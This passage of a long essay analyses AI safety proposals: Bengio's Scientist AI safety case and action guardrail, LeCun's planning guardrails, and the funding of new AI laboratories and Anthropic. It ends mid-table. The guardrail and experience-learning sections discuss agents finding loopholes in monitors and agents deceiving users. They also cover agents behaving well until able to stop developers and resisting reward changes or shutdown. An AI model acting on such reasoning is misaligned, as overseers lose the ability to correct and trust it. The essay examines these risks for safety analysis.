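The July 2026 paper is a safety case, an argument that a system is safe under stated conditions. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it would probably lead to some specified harm, even though a filter blocks any answer that the Predictor itself rates as too risky. ("Probably" here means with a probability above a limit that the developers set.) They prove that

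$$\text{chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor} \leq C \times R$$

If a huge number of Predictors were randomly generated and grouped by how well they fit the data, $R$ would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C$ is the factor by which training can increase this share.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because causing great harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps and the filter must wrongly approve all of them. If a Predictor with random errors approves each step with probability 0.1, only one in $10^{20}$ such Predictors would let the whole plan through. Even if training made them a million times more common, they would still be only one in $10^{14}$.

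My example assumes that the errors are independent. If one mistaken belief could cause all 20, $R$ might be close to one in ten, and the bound would offer little reassurance. The theorem does not show that $R$ and $C$ are small in a real system, so Bengio and colleagues have to argue for that separately.

Their whole case depends on these conditions:

- Developers train the Predictor from scratch on sorted data, without starting from an existing language model.
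- Training follows the rule of consequence invariance.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions in order to steer events through the Predictor's honest answers.
- Dangerous Predictors are rare among those that fit the data equally well, and training does not happen to favour them much.

The first condition is hard to meet because nobody has finished the sorting software. The paper lists what the software must do but gives no complete algorithm.

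Even if all the conditions hold, the result only concerns goals hidden inside the Predictor. It does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, malicious prompts, mistakes due to too little data or computing power, dangers that the data gives no hint of, groups of Predictors that interact, or agents built on top of a Predictor. LawZero's public summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the case as resting on assumptions and not as an absolute guarantee.

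### A guardrail for existing agents

LawZero's first intended product is a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they happen. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate program compares the forecasts with safety limits before allowing the installation. Bengio thinks society should set those limits, since they reflect how much risk people are willing to accept.

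Companies already monitor their agents, usually with either a small, simple monitor or a large language model, and Bengio sees a flaw in each. A clever agent may find a loophole in the small monitor. A large language model is harder to fool, but it has had the same kind of training as the agent, and he compares it to a prison guard who might be corrupt. As an example of the second method, Wiblin cited Anthropic, which he understood to be using its Mythos model to monitor itself.

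A good guardrail would make agents more attractive to buyers. A hospital or bank that currently considers agents too risky might buy them if a trustworthy system checked every action. The effect on total harm would depend on how much use grows. If a guardrail stops 80 percent of harmful actions, for example, total harm falls only if companies deploy fewer than five times as many agents.

Bengio hopes the guardrail will reduce the danger for a while and give researchers time to develop something better. But developers could respond to the extra safety by giving their agents wider permissions sooner, and the guardrail would then gain researchers little time.

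*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), a theoretical paper on the limits of filtering, raises a more technical objection. It concludes that a Scientist AI screening prompts sent to a more powerful agent could not reliably block all the harmful ones. The filter might work if the Scientist AI were as capable as the agent, but then there would be little reason to use the untrusted agent.

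Bengio accepts part of this. He told 80,000 Hours that no guardrail can withstand an agent trained to defeat it, because neural networks always make some mistakes. He proposes two remedies. The guardrail can estimate how reliable its own answer is and withhold approval when its uncertainty is high. Developers can also train the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's weak spots. A guardrail added to another company's agent has only the first of these protections.

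Wiblin estimated that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing cost. Bengio broadly agreed, but thought a guardrail could use less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. A cheaper guardrail would be easier to sell but also easier for a powerful agent to outwit.

### Why Bengio extended the design to agents

If a Scientist AI is capable enough to replace the agent, as the critics suggest, it has to be able to act. Bengio reached the same conclusion from market demand, telling Wiblin that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals". He added that his talks had focused too much on the system's lack of agency. Wiblin writes in his summary of the interview that customers' demand for agents had until recently been the biggest practical objection to the proposal.

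Bengio's solution is to ask the Predictor about actions. For each possible action, it estimates the probability of achieving the user's goal and the probability of causing harm. Suppose an agent has to free up storage space that several teams share, as in one of Gray Swan's tests, and the Predictor returns these invented estimates:

| Possible action | Chance of freeing enough space | Chance of serious harm |
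|---|---|---|
| Delete the largest file | 99% | 30% |
| Compress old records | 85% | 1% |
| Ask each team to delete something | 60% | 0.1% |

If the limit on harm is 5 percent, the system rules out deleting the file and compresses the records instead. An agent that uses only the first column deletes the file.

Wiblin recalled that people once criticised the proposal because it would be so easy to turn an oracle into an agent this way. Bengio now depends on that ease, but it also helps anyone who wants a reckless agent. If someone raises the limit in the example to 100 percent, the same honest Predictor recommends deleting the file. Bengio acknowledges that a person could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself, which is one reason he wants international agreements as well as better technology.

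The agentic version of Scientist AI, which might displace other agents, has no published safety guarantee. In April 2026 Bengio said that similar mathematics would give agents the same kind of guarantee as the non-agentic Predictor, but the paper published in July covers only the Predictor, and LawZero described agents as a subject of current research. The Predictor, which does have a guarantee, would mostly help companies sell the agents they already make.

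It is also uncertain whether such an agent could compete. Wiblin raised the old worry, close to Gwern's argument, that oracles will be less intelligent because they cannot learn by experiment. Bengio answered that a Scientist AI could learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next. He said it could also work out which experiment would teach it the most, and have the guardrail check that the experiment was safe.

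This partly answers Gwern's example of the robot arm, because records of a skilled robot would contain plenty of successful grips. But the most useful records for office work or programming probably come from agents trained by reinforcement learning. The safer agent would then depend, at least at first, on experience that the riskier ones had gathered.

Some people would not call a Scientist AI agent safe even if it worked perfectly, because an agent with no hidden goals could be very useful to a small group trying to seize lasting power. Bengio himself now thinks that a small group using AI to seize such power is probably more likely than humanity accidentally losing control of AI.

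### Why companies have not switched

Bengio thinks AI companies take risks they would rather avoid because they fear falling behind. He told 80,000 Hours that they do not know how to build systems that are both competitive and strongly guaranteed to be safe, and that if they did, using that method would give them a commercial advantage. This is the substitution argument applied to developers, who would drop the riskier method because the safer one served them just as well. Wiblin added that this would depend on the cost, and Bengio agreed.

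He expects the cost to be similar. Scientist AI can use the same kinds of neural network, the same chips and most of the same data, and it can benefit from other developers' improvements. Only the training objective and the way the data is sorted would change. A company could therefore adopt it without rebuilding everything, which makes it less vulnerable to lock-in than a design that needs new hardware.

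Bengio also thinks that Scientist AI could be more capable than current models. A current model's written reasoning can sound convincing without supporting its conclusion. In his design, the Predictor would assign a probability to each statement in an argument, and training would penalise arguments whose steps did not fit together. He also expects Scientist AI to cope better with unfamiliar situations because it would learn about causes, and the laws of physics stay the same when surface patterns in data change.

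Wiblin was sceptical. If Scientist AI were likely to be more capable, he said, companies would already be spending more money and assigning more people to it.

Bengio gave two explanations. One was that companies did not really understand the method, which he did not blame them for because he had not yet published the mathematics. The other was that, although they could afford to try something else, they were so occupied with short-term survival that they put all their attention into small changes to their current method.

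The first explanation weakened in July 2026, when he and his colleagues published the safety case. The second is plausible. Wiblin pointed out that a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI would fall behind its main rival if the method failed, so low investment is not strong evidence that the method is bad. But a company already behind has less to lose and might gain a great deal, and Wiblin asked whether one could be persuaded to try it. Bengio thought it possible but named no candidate, and said he would prefer that a coalition of governments fund the most advanced systems.

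### Experiments that could settle the argument

A fair test of Bengio's claim would compare a Scientist AI with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data. He told Wiblin that LawZero planned to compare the honesty and capability of fairly small models this way, with fewer than about 10 billion weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

LawZero also planned to continue training a larger existing model with the new method. This is much cheaper than starting from scratch but loses the mathematical guarantee. Researchers could still track whether deception falls as training continues and whether capability suffers.

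The second measurement has been difficult. LawZero found that most of the freely available models it tried scored lower on standard benchmarks after even a little extra training of any kind. Bengio suspects that the models' developers had trained them too closely to those benchmarks. A lower score after Scientist AI training might therefore mean that the model has become less capable, or only that it has lost some of its tuning to a particular test.

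LawZero's research page lists no results from either experiment, though it does list work on whether ordinary language models can detect when researchers interfere with their internal activity. Until LawZero publishes a comparison, companies have a mathematical argument about safety and a promising idea about capability, but no demonstration that they could switch without losing customers.

### Money and time

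LawZero had US\$30 million at its launch in June 2025 and later more than US\$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. Bengio cited about the same total in April 2026 and said he was negotiating with governments for much more. In February 2026, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* had named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation between the two countries.

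On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C\$300 million. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives \$300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). In an open letter the next month, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio put the commitment at more than \$200 million, presumably in US dollars, and said that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more.

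Bengio told Wiblin that hundreds of millions of dollars would be enough for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. Anthropic sold about \$81 billion of shares in November 2026, several hundred times what the two governments had promised LawZero.

Delay would make catching up more expensive. If a full-scale model costs \$2 billion today, and the cost of the largest training runs keeps growing 2.4-fold a year as it has in the past, a comparable model would cost about \$11.5 billion in two years. Customers would also have two more years of experience with other companies' agents by then.

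The guardrail has the best chance of being ready in time to make a difference, because it can start from an existing model and doesn't require any company to abandon its own method. Before a Scientist AI agent could displace other agents, however, LawZero would have to finish its design, show in small experiments that it works, raise billions of dollars and match competitors that were still improving. I doubt that a non-profit can do all this soon enough to take many customers from the leading companies. It would be much quicker for one of those companies to adopt the method, which is conceivable because switching to it would be easy.

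Bengio also hopes governments will help. He thinks they hesitate to regulate partly because they fear safety rules would give foreign rivals an advantage. He also thinks a proven way to build safe and competent AI would make regulation much easier. A convincing small model might therefore do more to displace dangerous AI by making regulation easier than by winning customers. But in his October letter Bengio wrote that he did not expect sufficient regulation in time, and he urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies.

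## Research crowded out at OpenAI and the new laboratories that took it up

Bengio argues that companies neglect Scientist AI because competition leaves them attention only for small changes to their existing method. If he is right, the same pressure should also crowd out research that is riskier than their current products. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2025, although people disagree about how much research it affected and whether that research was riskier.

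In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had outperformed OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that, according to ten current and former employees, OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The Irish Times also ran the article, under the title *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*.

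Researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that executives had often refused researchers who did not work on language models, or had granted them too little to test their ideas. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One person said that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the past year, so at least some of the shift began before the code red.

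This displacement happened on the supply side. Executives gave their limited chips to the work that competitors were threatening, and no customer had turned down a riskier product.

### Jerry Tworek and continual learning

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, was the most prominent researcher to leave. He had worked on GPT-4 and was in the core group behind o1 and o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He had therefore helped bring reinforcement learning back into OpenAI's main products. He now wanted to work on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows.

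Developers normally freeze a model's weights when training ends. The model can still use new information from a conversation or stored notes. Simply continuing the training tends to damage older knowledge.

A model with two weights shows why. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. With both weights at 1, the inputs (1, 1) give 2, which is the right answer to a first task. A second task requires the inputs (1, 0) to give 3. The second input is zero, so only the first weight affects the answer, and training raises that weight to 3. The model now solves the second task but answers 4 on the first. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both, but training doesn't change the second weight unless it includes the first task again. In a large model, each of billions of weights affects many tasks, and repeating all the old data whenever the model is trained on something new would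 take far too much computation.

Tworek considers continual learning one of the last important steps before AGI, which he thinks will probably arrive by 2029. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports that he told the podcast Core Memory he had once expected more reinforcement learning to lead directly to AGI. He also said large companies avoid risky research because they constantly have to look strong to keep users and justify the cost of their chips. He added that teams with fixed responsibilities find it hard to work together, and that researchers on very high salaries don't want to risk their jobs on an idea that may fail.

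People close to Tworek said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more staff and computing power, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Tworek left in January 2026 to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

Pachocki's reasons make this a less clear case of a product crowding out research. According to people familiar with the dispute, he disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language model architecture was more promising. He might have refused the request even at a laboratory with no customers. Commercial pressure and scientific judgement both favoured language models, and outsiders cannot tell which led to the refusal.

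### OpenAI's reply

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the employees' description. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment, with hundreds of projects exploring questions beyond any single product. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, also denied that the company had neglected long-term research.

Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose OpenAI devotes 60 of every 100 chips to long-term research, and 57 of those 60 go to language models. Chen would be right that research gets the majority, but researchers who wanted to work on something other than language models would be competing for the remaining three. One former senior employee described roughly this situation, saying that leaders were willing in theory to support other research but made it very difficult to get resources for it.

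Chen also said the research was leading towards "an automated researcher". AI that can do AI research is central to the feedback loop that many safety researchers fear most, so the work OpenAI kept is not obviously safer than the work it dropped. The employees complained that OpenAI had narrowed its methods, but none of them said it had lowered its ambitions.

The pressure also affected people working to make the product safer. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how OpenAI's models should behave, left for Anthropic. Two people familiar with her departure said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT.

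A commercial product could in principle reduce a company's need for risky research. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argues that the company's real advantage is now ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, because their habits are harder for a rival to overcome than a technical lead. A company that relied on those habits could let its technology fall a little behind. But a former employee said that OpenAI had less freedom to slow down because its rivals had stronger models, and the code red suggests that Altman was unwilling to rely on users' habits.

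### Core Automation

Fortune (2026) reported that Tworek had founded Core Automation by early February 2026. The company is a "neolab", a new research company that well-known researchers start to pursue advanced AI before they have a product.

Core Automation aims to become the most automated AI laboratory, starting with its own research. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes the company's plans to develop learning algorithms that go beyond today's pre-training and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than transformers. The company therefore shares OpenAI's goal of automating research but is pursuing it through different methods.

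According to The Decoder, Tworek first sought up to \$1 billion to develop AI that needs much less training data. He seems to have started with less, as Sacra's *Core Automation* puts the first round at \$100 million, at a \$1 billion valuation, with the chipmaker Nvidia among the investors. By May the company was discussing another round that would value it at about \$4 billion. In August 2026 Axios (2026) found a regulatory filing in which the company sought up to \$500 million more, and noted that the company had already attracted staff from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

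### Four other laboratories

**Ineffable Intelligence**, David Silver's London company, aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning, with systems that discover things by trial and error instead of learning mainly from human writing. It raised \$1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed round ever. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three of the people who joined Silver that year had worked with him on AlphaStar, before language models displaced most such work at the leading laboratories. About seven years after AlphaStar, they are working together again, with far more money than a games project would need.

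**AMI Labs**, in Paris, is the company of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. It raised \$1.03 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises \$1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeCun thinks language models will not lead to human-level AI. His company is developing world models, which predict the next state of an environment rather than the next word. For example, a world model might predict where a pushed cup will end up.

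**Safe Superintelligence** promises to build only "a safe superintelligence". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two others in June 2024. It has about 50 employees and no public roadmap, so outsiders cannot tell how its method differs from those used to build language models.

**Oak Lab** is the newest laboratory, announced in July 2026 by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his colleague Khurram Javed. They believe the world is too big for any model to learn in advance, so an agent has to keep learning while it runs. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that their algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, which rules out the obvious remedy in the two-weight example. Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much as a few light bulbs.

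Of these companies, only Core Automation came directly out of OpenAI's dispute over resources. Sutskever had left long before the code red. LeCun had clashed with Meta's leaders over the direction of research, as Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) notes, so his case is fairly similar to Tworek's. Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, another research company committed to reinforcement learning, because they thought current deep learning methods were too weak. So not all the money behind neolabs funds research that successful products pushed out.

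### How much money neolabs have raised

The most quoted total for neolab funding comes from an interested party, Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in several neolabs. It counts more than 40 neolabs and estimates that they have raised over \$40 billion since SSI's founding, with \$15 billion going to those pursuing general intelligence.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni made a separate count for GeekWire in May 2026 and found that 12 laboratories had raised more than \$29 billion. Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus accounts for \$16.2 billion of this, which leaves about \$13.4 billion for the other 11, close to Radical's \$15 billion. Etzioni has been a venture partner at another firm, so he is not a complete outsider, but he is much more sceptical and expects most of these companies to return nothing to their investors.

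Both totals are probably out of date. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, an analysis by a forecasting company, credits SSI with about \$8 billion, including \$5 billion that Nvidia invested in July, and Reflection AI with about \$4.6 billion. With those figures, Etzioni's total without Prometheus rises to about \$21 billion. A broader measure from Dealroom is on a similar scale. By about April 2026, investors had put \$18.8 billion that year into AI start-ups founded since the beginning of 2025, though that figure includes many companies that are not neolabs and leaves out SSI.

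By Radical's count, the leading laboratories have raised nearly \$400 billion. The neolabs' \$21 billion is about 5 percent of that, but about four times what OpenAI and Anthropic together raised in the seven years before ChatGPT. Neolabs can afford to search for a new method, but most could not afford to train a model as large as today's biggest.

### The case that learning from experience is more dangerous

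Silver and Sutton set out their programme in an April 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argue that human data is running short in fields such as mathematics and science, and that it cannot teach a system what people have not yet discovered. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then produced 100 million more using software that checks proofs.

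They want agents to learn this way in the wider world, over months or years instead of one conversation at a time. Rewards would come from measurable results and not from a person's opinion of each step. A fitness assistant, for example, might work as follows:

1. The user asks to get fitter.
2. A separate neural network turns the request into a reward, by combining measurements such as resting heart rate and hours of sleep.
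3. The agent tries different advice and learns which advice raises the reward.
4. The user says whether the results are satisfactory, and the network adjusts the reward.

Silver and Sutton accept that this brings risks. An agent that acts alone for long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that moves away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand. But they also see safety advantages. An agent that keeps learning can notice when its behaviour upsets people and change it. If someone rewards it for making paperclips, people can correct the reward before it uses up the world's resources. Progress that depends on physical experiments, such as drug trials, would also be slower than progress inside a computer.

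Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AGI, replied that their plan leaves the technical alignment problem unsolved. The fourth step rewards whatever makes the user report satisfaction. Giving good advice is one way to do that, but a sufficiently capable agent could also deceive or pressure the user.

Developers usually deal with such behaviour by watching for it, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes argues that this works only while the agent misbehaves where they can see it. An agent that understands how its developers will respond can behave well until it can stop them. The paperclip remedy has the same weakness, because an agent that wants paperclips will expect to make fewer if people change its reward, which gives it a reason to stop them. In Byrnes's view, most people are kind partly because they have innate social drives, and nobody yet knows how to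 write a reward that produces the equivalent in a machine. He expects callous indifference by default. He is worried partly because he accepts that learning from experience could produce very powerful AI.

Language model agents have some of the same problems, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, but they start by imitating people and do much of their reasoning in words. A system that learned almost everything from its own experience would do neither, so after an incident investigators might find no record of its reasoning that they could read. Silver and Sutton themselves doubt that human language is the best medium for a machine's thoughts.

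Bengio's work suggests a counterargument. He suspects that language models learned to protect other AI systems by imitating people, and a system trained without human data could not pick up the habit that way. This is an advantage, but a small one if Byrnes is right, because a goal-seeking agent would have its own reasons to resist shutdown.

### Models that never stop changing

Continual learning raises a separate difficulty, whatever the source of the data. Drexler's services could stay fixed between releases, but a model that learns from each customer comes to differ somewhat from the one its developer tested. If 10,000 companies each have a copy that keeps learning as they use it, there will soon be 10,000 different models, and an unwanted behavior may appear in only a few of them.

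Developers could limit what a copy can learn, or test it again after every thousand updates. Either precaution would cost money and remove some of the benefit. Continual learning could also improve safety if it let people correct a mistake immediately instead of waiting for the next version.

If Oak Lab achieved its goal, caps on computation would become nearly useless to regulators, even if the resulting agents were well behaved. Aguirre's plan to control AI through computing power depends on advanced systems needing large numbers of scarce, expensive chips. If each of Sutton's agents ran on 20 watts, a 100-megawatt data centre could run 5 million of them, and a household could run several. Nobody has come close to building such an agent.

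### LeCun's claim that his approach is safer

LeCun argues that language models are hard to control because they produce one word after another, with only the tendencies they acquired in training to keep them within bounds. A clever prompt can defeat those tendencies. He proposes a system that plans by searching. It considers a possible series of actions, uses its world model to predict the result, and calculates a cost that is lower the better the result serves the task. It then looks for the series with the lowest cost that also satisfies a set of guardrails:

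$$\text{choose actions } a \text{ to minimise } C(\text{predicted result of } a), \text{ subject to } G(\text{predicted result of } a) \leq \text{limit}$$

Here $C$ is the cost and $G$ measures whatever a guardrail restricts. A kitchen robot might have a guardrail that limits how fast it moves a knife when somebody is nearby. The robot applies the rule every time it plans, so rewording a request can't override it. LeCun therefore considers such systems controllable by design.

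His approach addresses one weakness of language models. It resembles Bengio's design for an agent, and in both, a guardrail is only as good as the prediction it checks. If the world model misses a child behind the counter, a plan that would injure the child can pass. The guardrails also have to cover every serious harm. Byrnes raised this sort of objection to LeCun's design in 2023, arguing that nobody knows how to specify costs that would keep a highly capable planner friendly. A short list of rules may be enough for a warehouse robot, but the list for a system that matches people across most cognitive work would have to cover plans that its writers could not have thought of.

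The risks therefore differ between these laboratories. Ineffable's approach seems more dangerous than current language models, if Byrnes is even partly right. AMI's might be safer for narrow physical tasks, and SSI has published too little for anyone to judge. Core Automation raises two concerns, models that keep changing and automated research, but the second also applies to OpenAI.

### What research loses when it moves

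A researcher who leaves a large company gives up its chips, its data and many colleagues. Radical Ventures says that computing typically takes well over half of a neolab's spending, and that the main constraint is now guaranteed access to computing power for several years, rather than money. Axios says that competing at the frontier also requires data and a tolerance for prolonged losses, which favour established companies.

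FutureSearch has tried to estimate how far behind this leaves neolabs. These are its figures for the three that appear in both its forecasts and the descriptions above:

| Laboratory | Money raised | Forecast computing power, end of 2028 | Forecast date of first frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | about \$8 billion | 0.29 gigawatts | April 2031 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | \$1.1 billion | 0.16 gigawatts | October 2036 |
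| AMI Labs | about \$1 billion | 0.028 gigawatts | June 2039 |

OpenAI's Stargate project is heading towards about ten gigawatts, roughly 34 times the forecast for SSI. The forecast dates for a frontier model are medians with very wide ranges. SSI's range runs from November 2027 to July 2039, and the ranges for the other two laboratories include never producing one. FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any new laboratory has anything serious.

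In the forecasts, a model counts as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index, or if reporting and independent experts establish that an unreleased model is that good. This definition suits companies that make language models. FutureSearch acknowledges that AMI's success would barely show up on such measures, and says Ineffable's late forecast date is not a judgement of its ambition. A system trained by experience could become dangerous long before it ranked highly on an index of chatbots.

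If FutureSearch is right about the incumbents, crowding out other research at OpenAI did little for safety, because that research would have come too late to matter and the resources went to the method that will produce superintelligence first. Displacement reduces risk here only if language models stop improving before they become very dangerous and one of the neglected methods leads to AGI. Many neolab founders believe roughly that both conditions hold.

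In that case, the delay matters, and its first part has been short. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 and had \$1.1 billion by April, a computing partnership with Google Cloud by the summer and six senior colleagues by September. Chips are also available for now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, finds that a lot of the world's AI computing power is not used by the top laboratories, though it warns that they may take a much larger share within a few years.

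Moving a project to a new laboratory can even increase the amount of research done on it. Suppose a company stops a project with ten researchers, and six of them continue it elsewhere at half their former speed because they have fewer chips. The work shrinks from ten units to three. If investors then pay for 14 more researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else, the new laboratory has 20 people at half speed, and the work is back at ten. Any further hiring takes it above its original level. Tworek's research may already have grown in this way, since OpenAI refused him the staff and computing power he wanted and investors then gave him \$100 million. However, some of his recruits came from Anthropic and DeepMind, and their departure presumably slowed their previous projects.

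Neolabs also lose researchers to established laboratories, which weakens them. Barret Zoph left Thinking Machines, the neolab he had co-founded, for OpenAI in January 2026, the same month Tworek left OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that at least two more Thinking Machines researchers were leaving, one of them also for OpenAI. In Radical Ventures' base case, a cloud computing giant, a leading AI laboratory or a large business software company absorbs a neolab's staff and technology. Microsoft did this to Inflection AI in 2024 by hiring its team and licensing its technology.

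A large company can therefore drop a speculative project, let investors pay for the risky years and buy the results if the idea works. Google is already well placed to do this with Silver's research. Silver no longer works there, but Google has invested in Ineffable and supplies it with computing power.

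## Whether product revenue pays for riskier research

Google can afford to fund Silver's research because it already sells other products. Customers of AI companies may also be funding such research without meaning to. If a company spends the income from a useful assistant on a more capable and less predictable model, sales of the assistant pay for the system it was supposed to displace. This is probably the strongest objection to the substitution argument, because higher sales of the safer product would then fund more of the dangerous work.

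OpenAI and Anthropic are building models that are more capable and riskier than the ones they sell today, including models that can do AI research. Both companies would say that developing these models is less dangerous if they do it than if someone else does.

### Why the companies started selling

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that relied on donations. In March 2019 it created a for-profit arm, whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI's leaders said they would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure let them raise that much while keeping to their mission.

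When Microsoft invested \$1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it planned to license its technology instead. Eleven months later, it announced its first product, paid access to its language models, and described commercial products as a way to make sure it had enough funding.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, gives a similar reason. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that commercial success allows it to do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. It also argues that safety researchers need to study frontier models because some dangers may appear only in very capable systems. People who accept this argument can welcome the revenue, but those who think frontier research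 is itself the danger can cite Anthropic's own statement that commercial success makes it possible.

Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 share sale connects products and research even more closely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. He says Anthropic told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed to do this.

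### Anthropic's accounts

The prospectus contained Anthropic's first public audited accounts. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows \$16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that annual revenue rose from \$41 million in 2023 to \$386 million in 2024 and \$4.6 billion in 2025. The quarterly figures below combine Rijo's with those in Sacra's *Anthropic*, and some come from subtracting one reported total from another. Computing includes training, experiments and serving customers.

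| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing cost per \$1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | \$0.4 billion | \$0.9 billion | \$2.51 |
| Q2 2025 | \$0.8 billion | \$1.4 billion | \$1.77 |
| Q3 2025 | \$1.4 billion | \$2.0 billion | \$1.48 |
| Q4 2025 | \$2.0 billion | about \$3 billion | about \$1.50 |
| Q1 2026 | \$4.7 billion | \$3.4 billion | \$0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | \$11.6 billion | \$5.6 billion | \$0.48 |
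| Q3 2026 | \$17.0 billion | \$9.9 billion | \$0.58 |

In early 2025, revenue covered less than half of Anthropic's computing bill, and investors paid for the rest. Its operating loss that year was more than \$8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, \$518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). By the first half of 2026, customers were paying for everything, including research. Operations brought in \$3.9 billion more cash than they used, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

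Anthropic's savings also suggest that customers have supplied more than two-thirds of what it has spent since its founding. By the end of June 2026 the company had raised \$141.1 billion and still held \$131.7 billion, so it had used only about \$9 billion of its investors' money. Its customers had paid about \$21 billion by then. This comparison ignores interest and the timing of payments.

How much of the spending goes to research is harder to establish. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 at \$2.4 billion and the cost of computing and infrastructure for research at \$9.7 billion. These cannot both be computing costs, because they add up to \$12.1 billion and the total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows \$8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) is only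 \$8.9 billion. The \$9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay.

If the \$2.4 billion is right, up to \$6.5 billion of computing, or 73 percent, went to training, experiments and anything else that did not serve paying customers. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives \$1.3 billion, or 56 percent. Research would then have grown both in total and as a share of computing while sales grew rapidly. But Anthropic would have spent only 15 cents per dollar of revenue on serving customers, which is surprisingly little, so I would not rely on the exact percentages.

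The share sale's base offering raised about \$81 billion, roughly three times what Anthropic had spent on computing since the start of 2025. Anthropic's own proceeds were probably smaller, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep the money. EconoTimes lists infrastructure, operating costs and staff among the possible uses of the proceeds.

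Anthropic has ordered the chips for its next models and now depends on selling more of its current ones to pay for them. Sacra puts Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease computing at about \$895 billion, with \$69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total only \$68 billion, and some of that has to pay for other things. Kahn reports that Anthropic told investors it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

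### A smaller share of a larger total

A company can devote a shrinking share of its computing to research and still do more research every year. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips and uses 70 of them for research. A year later it has 300 chips, but customers now need 156 of them. The research share has fallen from 70 percent to 48 percent, while the number of research chips has risen from 70 to 144. In general, if $s$ is the research share and $C$ is total computing,

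$$\text{research computing} = s \times C$$

The amount of research falls only if its share of computing shrinks by a larger factor than total computing grows. Computing tripled in the example, so the laboratory would have done less research than in the first year only if that share had fallen below 23.3 percent.

OpenAI seems to have followed roughly this path. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent \$3 billion on training, \$1 billion on research computing and \$1.8 billion on serving users in 2024. Most of the computing for research and development went to experiments rather than the final training of released models.

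Epoch has not published an equivalent breakdown for 2025, but two of its other estimates allow a rough one. It expects OpenAI to spend about \$50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which puts 2025 at about \$17 billion. It also estimates that serving users cost OpenAI \$4 billion between August and December 2025, when revenue was \$6 billion. If serving costs were the same share of revenue all year, they came to about \$8.7 billion.

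| OpenAI's computing | 2024 | 2025 (rough) |
|---|---|---|
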